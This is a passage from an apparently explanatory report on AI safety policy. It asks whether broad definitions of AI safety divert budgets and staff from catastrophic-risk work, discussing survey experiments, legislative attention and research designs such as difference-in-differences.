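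Putting catastrophic risk in its own statute does not fully protect the staff who enforce it from being reassigned, because an attorney general usually enforces consumer protection and privacy laws too. Suppose the office has five lawyers who understand AI, and parents file hundreds of complaints about chatbots while no frontier developer reports an incident. The attorney general would sensibly assign most of the lawyers to the chatbot complaints, leaving fewer for frontier-model enforcement even though the two laws have separate definitions.

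If New York's office does more checking than California's over the next few years, its dedicated funding would be a plausible reason, since the two states' definitions are almost identical. Researchers could compare the number of staff assigned to frontier-model laws, the framework reviews they complete and the penalties they seek. It is too early to include Illinois, where frameworks and audits don't begin until 2028.

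### Survey experiments on worry about AI

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the reverse claim, made by some critics, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits.

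The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments were large enough to rule out a big distraction effect. Suppose each one had 3,600 participants, split evenly among the three kinds of headline. Researchers would usually detect a difference between groups of about 0.11 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 2 points. They could miss a much smaller effect, but it would hardly justify the critics' strong claims.

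The result provides little evidence about budgets, though. The diversion claim is that attention to bias and similar harms takes resources from work on catastrophic risk, whereas Hoes and Gilardi tested whether attention to catastrophe reduces worry about other harms. They also surveyed members of the public, who don't write definitions or divide appropriations.

Worry ratings also don't force trade-offs the way a budget does. A person can rate both bias and bioweapons 9 out of 10, but a director with $10 million can't spend all of it on each. An experimenter could test the diversion claim more directly by asking participants to divide $100 among several AI risks, so that extra money for one would have to come from the others.

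*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The experiments don't refute that argument, because it concerns institutions.

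### Legislators' attention and researchers' topics

Congress can divide its attention among AI subjects without widening any definition. When the House Science Committee approved the CAISI bill in June 2026, it also approved at least eight other bills on AI or data centers, with subjects including AI education, model documentation, the origin of digital content and data center energy use. Even if CAISI's mandate had been limited to mass-casualty risks, the committee would have had those bills to consider.

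A researcher could roughly measure legislators' attention by using hearing transcripts to count the minutes members spend on each risk before and after a committee changes a definition. A member can spend an hour on a subject and then vote against funding it, so the researcher should also track staff assignments and later appropriations.

The topics of published safety research are also weak evidence. The breakdown of AI companies' safety papers shows what those companies chose to publish when no statute defined safety research. A law could change those choices, but a single set of percentages can't show that it did. None of the budgets, grant calls or surveys described here directly tests the claim that broad definitions divert resources.

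### A workable test

A researcher could compare a funder whose mandate changed with a similar one whose mandate did not, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The invented figures below show a funder that narrowed its definition and a comparison funder that kept its definition unchanged.

| | Catastrophic-risk grants before | Catastrophic-risk grants after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
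| Funder with the narrower definition | 50% of £10 million (£5 million) | 70% of £20 million (£14 million) | 20 points, £9 million |
| Comparison funder | 50% of £10 million (£5 million) | 60% of £18 million (£10.8 million) | 10 points, £5.8 million |
| Estimated effect of narrowing | | | 10 points, £3.2 million |

The better estimate of the effect is £3.2 million, because catastrophic-risk grants also grew at the comparison funder, presumably for reasons unrelated to any definition. Looking only at the first funder would give £9 million. The researcher should report both the share and the amount of money, since one can rise while the other falls. Coders should classify projects without knowing their dates or funders. The two funders' portfolios should also have followed similar trends before the change.

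The UK institute is the obvious candidate, with Open Philanthropy as a possible comparison. Transformer, which Open Philanthropy funds, calculated that the foundation supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the Alignment Project began. But the foundation might move its own money elsewhere if it saw the British government paying for alignment research, which would make the effect of the government's change look larger than it was. The Frontier Model Forum's 11 grants are too few to serve as a comparison by themselves.

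Effects of this kind are hard to detect in small portfolios. If each funder had 60 projects before the change and 60 after, and about half of them concerned catastrophic risk, chance alone could easily produce an apparent effect of up to 25 percentage points. The 10-point effect in the table could therefore be due to chance. To detect an effect of that size, researchers would need several funders that changed their mandates, or many years of grants.

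Other events would also interfere with a study of the February 2025 change. The institute was promised more money after the security incidents of 2026, and Computer Weekly reports that the government is moving it into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The study should probably end before either event. It would then cover less than two years, and the change in mandate may have been small anyway.

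CAISI could provide a cleaner test if Congress passes H.R. 9363, which adds subjects to the center's work. NIST's other AI research would be a good comparison because it depends on the same agency and appropriations subcommittee but would keep its current purposes. CAISI would have to start recording staff time and spending by subject before the bill passes, since nobody could reconstruct those figures reliably afterward.

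A grant agency could learn more by randomly dividing 200 universities into two groups and having each group compete for $10 million. One group's call for proposals would cover only mass-casualty misuse and loss of control, while the other's would also cover bias and reliability. Comparing the winning projects would show how much the broader wording lowers s when B is fixed.

Measuring how the definition of AI safety affects budgets requires asking the people who decide them. Researchers could describe an AI safety program to state legislators, randomly choosing a narrow or broad definition, and ask how much they would appropriate. If a tenth of the 7,386 state legislators replied, the survey could detect an average difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation between the two versions. Legislators answering a survey don't have to take the money from anything else, so their answers would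 probably exaggerate what they would spend. Asking them to divide a fixed budget among AI safety, schools and roads would be more realistic.
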